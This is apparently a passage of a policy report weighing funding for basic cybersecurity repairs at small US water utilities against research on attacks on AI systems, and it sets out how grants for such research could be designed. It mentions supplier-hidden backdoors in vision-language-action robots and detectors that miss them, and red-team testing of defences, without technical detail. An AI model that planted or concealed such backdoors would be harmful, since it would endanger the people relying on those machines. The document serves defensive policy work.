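American law places few security duties on small water systems. A 2018 law requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, which leaves out towns the size of Braham. The Environmental Protection Agency tried in 2023 to have state inspectors check cybersecurity, but withdrew the requirement within months, after several states and water associations sued.

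The White House launched Project Watershed 250, which offers free cybersecurity help to water utilities, in Texas on 31 August 2026, having worked on it since before the July attacks. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* promises assessments, hands-on repairs and new defensive measures for participating utilities, in a state with more than 7,400 public water systems and 3,000 wastewater plants. The free help is open to rural providers, and private security companies supply some of the expertise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure*.

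CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector* reports that the pilot will last six months and is meant to "find out what works". To do that, its organisers would need to count exposed controllers before and after, record the cost per utility, and compare participants with similar utilities that didn't take part. If they publish only the number of utilities helped, other states won't know which services to copy.

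Other federal decisions have worked against this effort. The government cut resources at CISA, the agency that would normally lead such work, during the year before April 2026, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). An executive order in June directed agencies to make AI security tools easier for local utilities to get, S&P Global reports, but utilities still need staff to use them.

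The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* on 17 November 2026, with 18 recommendations for Congress and the administration. The recommendations draw on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from industry, government and the security community. They cover basic cybersecurity, AI-assisted defence of industrial systems, and keeping services going during a disruption. They include stronger requirements for secure design, protection for old equipment that owners can't update, and more money for operators with few resources (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

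The OT Cyber Coalition describes itself as a group of leading cybersecurity vendors, and its founders include Claroty, Forescout and Nozomi Networks. Its members would gain if Congress gave utilities more to spend on security, especially if it subsidised AI-assisted monitoring. The advice may still be good, and the recommendations on keeping services going deserve the least suspicion, because a utility can practise running its pumps by hand without buying much software.

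John Strand, who owns the firm Black Hills Information Security, raised a different objection, telling The IT Nerd that the advice is excellent but that the industry needed it 15 or 20 years ago. Some old systems can't easily be replaced or even separated from the network without endangering the service they run, which suggests that money isn't the only obstacle.

### New research or known repairs

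The attacks on water systems in 2026 support the case for repair. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that many of the devices had default passwords or none. Research on adversarial examples would therefore not have protected them.

Repair is especially good value if the money goes to plants that are actually exposed. Suppose attackers disrupt 100 of 50,000 small utilities a year, and all 100 are among 2,000 with controllers open to the internet. Both the 100 and the 2,000 are illustrative. A programme that fully protects 500 utilities chosen at random would prevent

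500 × 100 / 50,000 = 1 disruption a year.

If it protects 500 of the exposed ones, it would prevent

500 × 100 / 2,000 = 25.

Public scanning services already show which controllers are exposed to the internet, so funders can find the utilities that run them as easily as attackers can. A foundation that selects applicants by revenue alone could miss most of these utilities, because a utility that doesn't know its controller is online is unlikely to apply.

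The best argument for funding defensive research now is that it takes years. TrojAI began in 2019, long before robots with vision-language-action models were common, and its detectors can still miss a backdoor that a supplier has hidden carefully. If a city finds in 2030 that its delivery robots contain a backdoor, it won't be able to buy a finished detector that month. Companies are choosing how to build these machines now, and adding a separate safety layer to a design is much cheaper than adding one to a fleet already in use.

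DARPA said that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings. A sceptic would take that as a reason to spend the money elsewhere, but DARPA concludes that the risk to military systems is largely unknown. This is a convincing argument for funding research on battlefield systems, where the opponent is a state with skilled people and a strong motive. It is much less convincing for a waterworks that still uses a factory-default password, because an attacker could get in without attacking the AI.

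Research budgets are also too small to solve the repair problem. If DARPA or a charity moved $10 million from research to the 50,000 small utilities, each would get $200. The same sum could pay for several years of testing on commercial robots, and every maker could use the results. But $10 million would also be enough to help hundreds of the most exposed utilities, so research is the better use of the money only if the repair money is spread evenly.

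Strand's objection also makes the choice less clear-cut. If a utility can't replace or isolate a controller, someone has to research how to protect it in place. That research could produce a cheap device that blocks changes to the controller's program, or a way to test an update on a copy of the controller before installing it. This work is less glamorous than fooling a neural network, but it would probably prevent more harm over the next few years.

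For water and power, most new money should go to exposed plants first, with a smaller part for equipment that nobody knows how to repair. For robots and vehicles, research on attacks against AI should have priority, because the AI is inside the control loop and makers will increasingly have to pay for ordinary repairs themselves. Plants should get more of this research before they let a language model set a chemical dose. Legislators and large charities can choose among all these uses, but few other funders can. DARPA can't spend its budget on a town's firewall, and the Community Cyber Resilience Foundation isn't set up to study patches.

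### What a good grant would require

A funder that chooses which research to support should pay for access to commercial products. If the grant covers buying or renting a product on the open market, the researchers can name it once its maker has had time to respond. The team that tried traffic-sign attacks on production cars had agreed not to name the cars. The application should also state which safety layer the researchers will leave switched on, since an attack on a robot without a bumper is weak evidence of what would happen to a robot with one.

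*Shared test beds* make sense for equipment that no university could afford alone. NREL, a US energy laboratory, lets technology companies and utilities try defences on a simulated grid connected to more than 20 megawatts of energy hardware. Researchers know the SWaT recordings too well, which weakens results based on them. To avoid the same problem, the grant should pay the test bed's staff to stage new attacks every year and keep some secret until the defences are final.

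For *adaptive testing*, the funder could reserve a fifth of the budget for a second team, which receives the finished defence with its code and tries to break it. The designers shouldn't choose that team, because they have little reason to want a flaw found in their own work.

*Publication of failures* matters because readers otherwise get far too high an estimate of how well attacks transfer. Suppose an attack works on 20% of products, and laboratories publish every success but only one failure in ten. The share of successes in the literature would then be

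0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%.

A funder can prevent selective reporting by registering the planned tests beforehand and withholding the last payment until all the results are public, including those for products that resisted the attack. If journals don't want those results, a plain table on a website is enough.

Finally, before the experiments start, the applicant needs a plan for dangerous findings that covers whom the team will tell, how long the maker will have to respond, and which details the team will withhold. The plan should also name someone outside the team to settle disagreements with the maker, who will usually want to delay publication. If the weakness is in a public model, the team could share the attack itself only with laboratories that agree to test defences against it.
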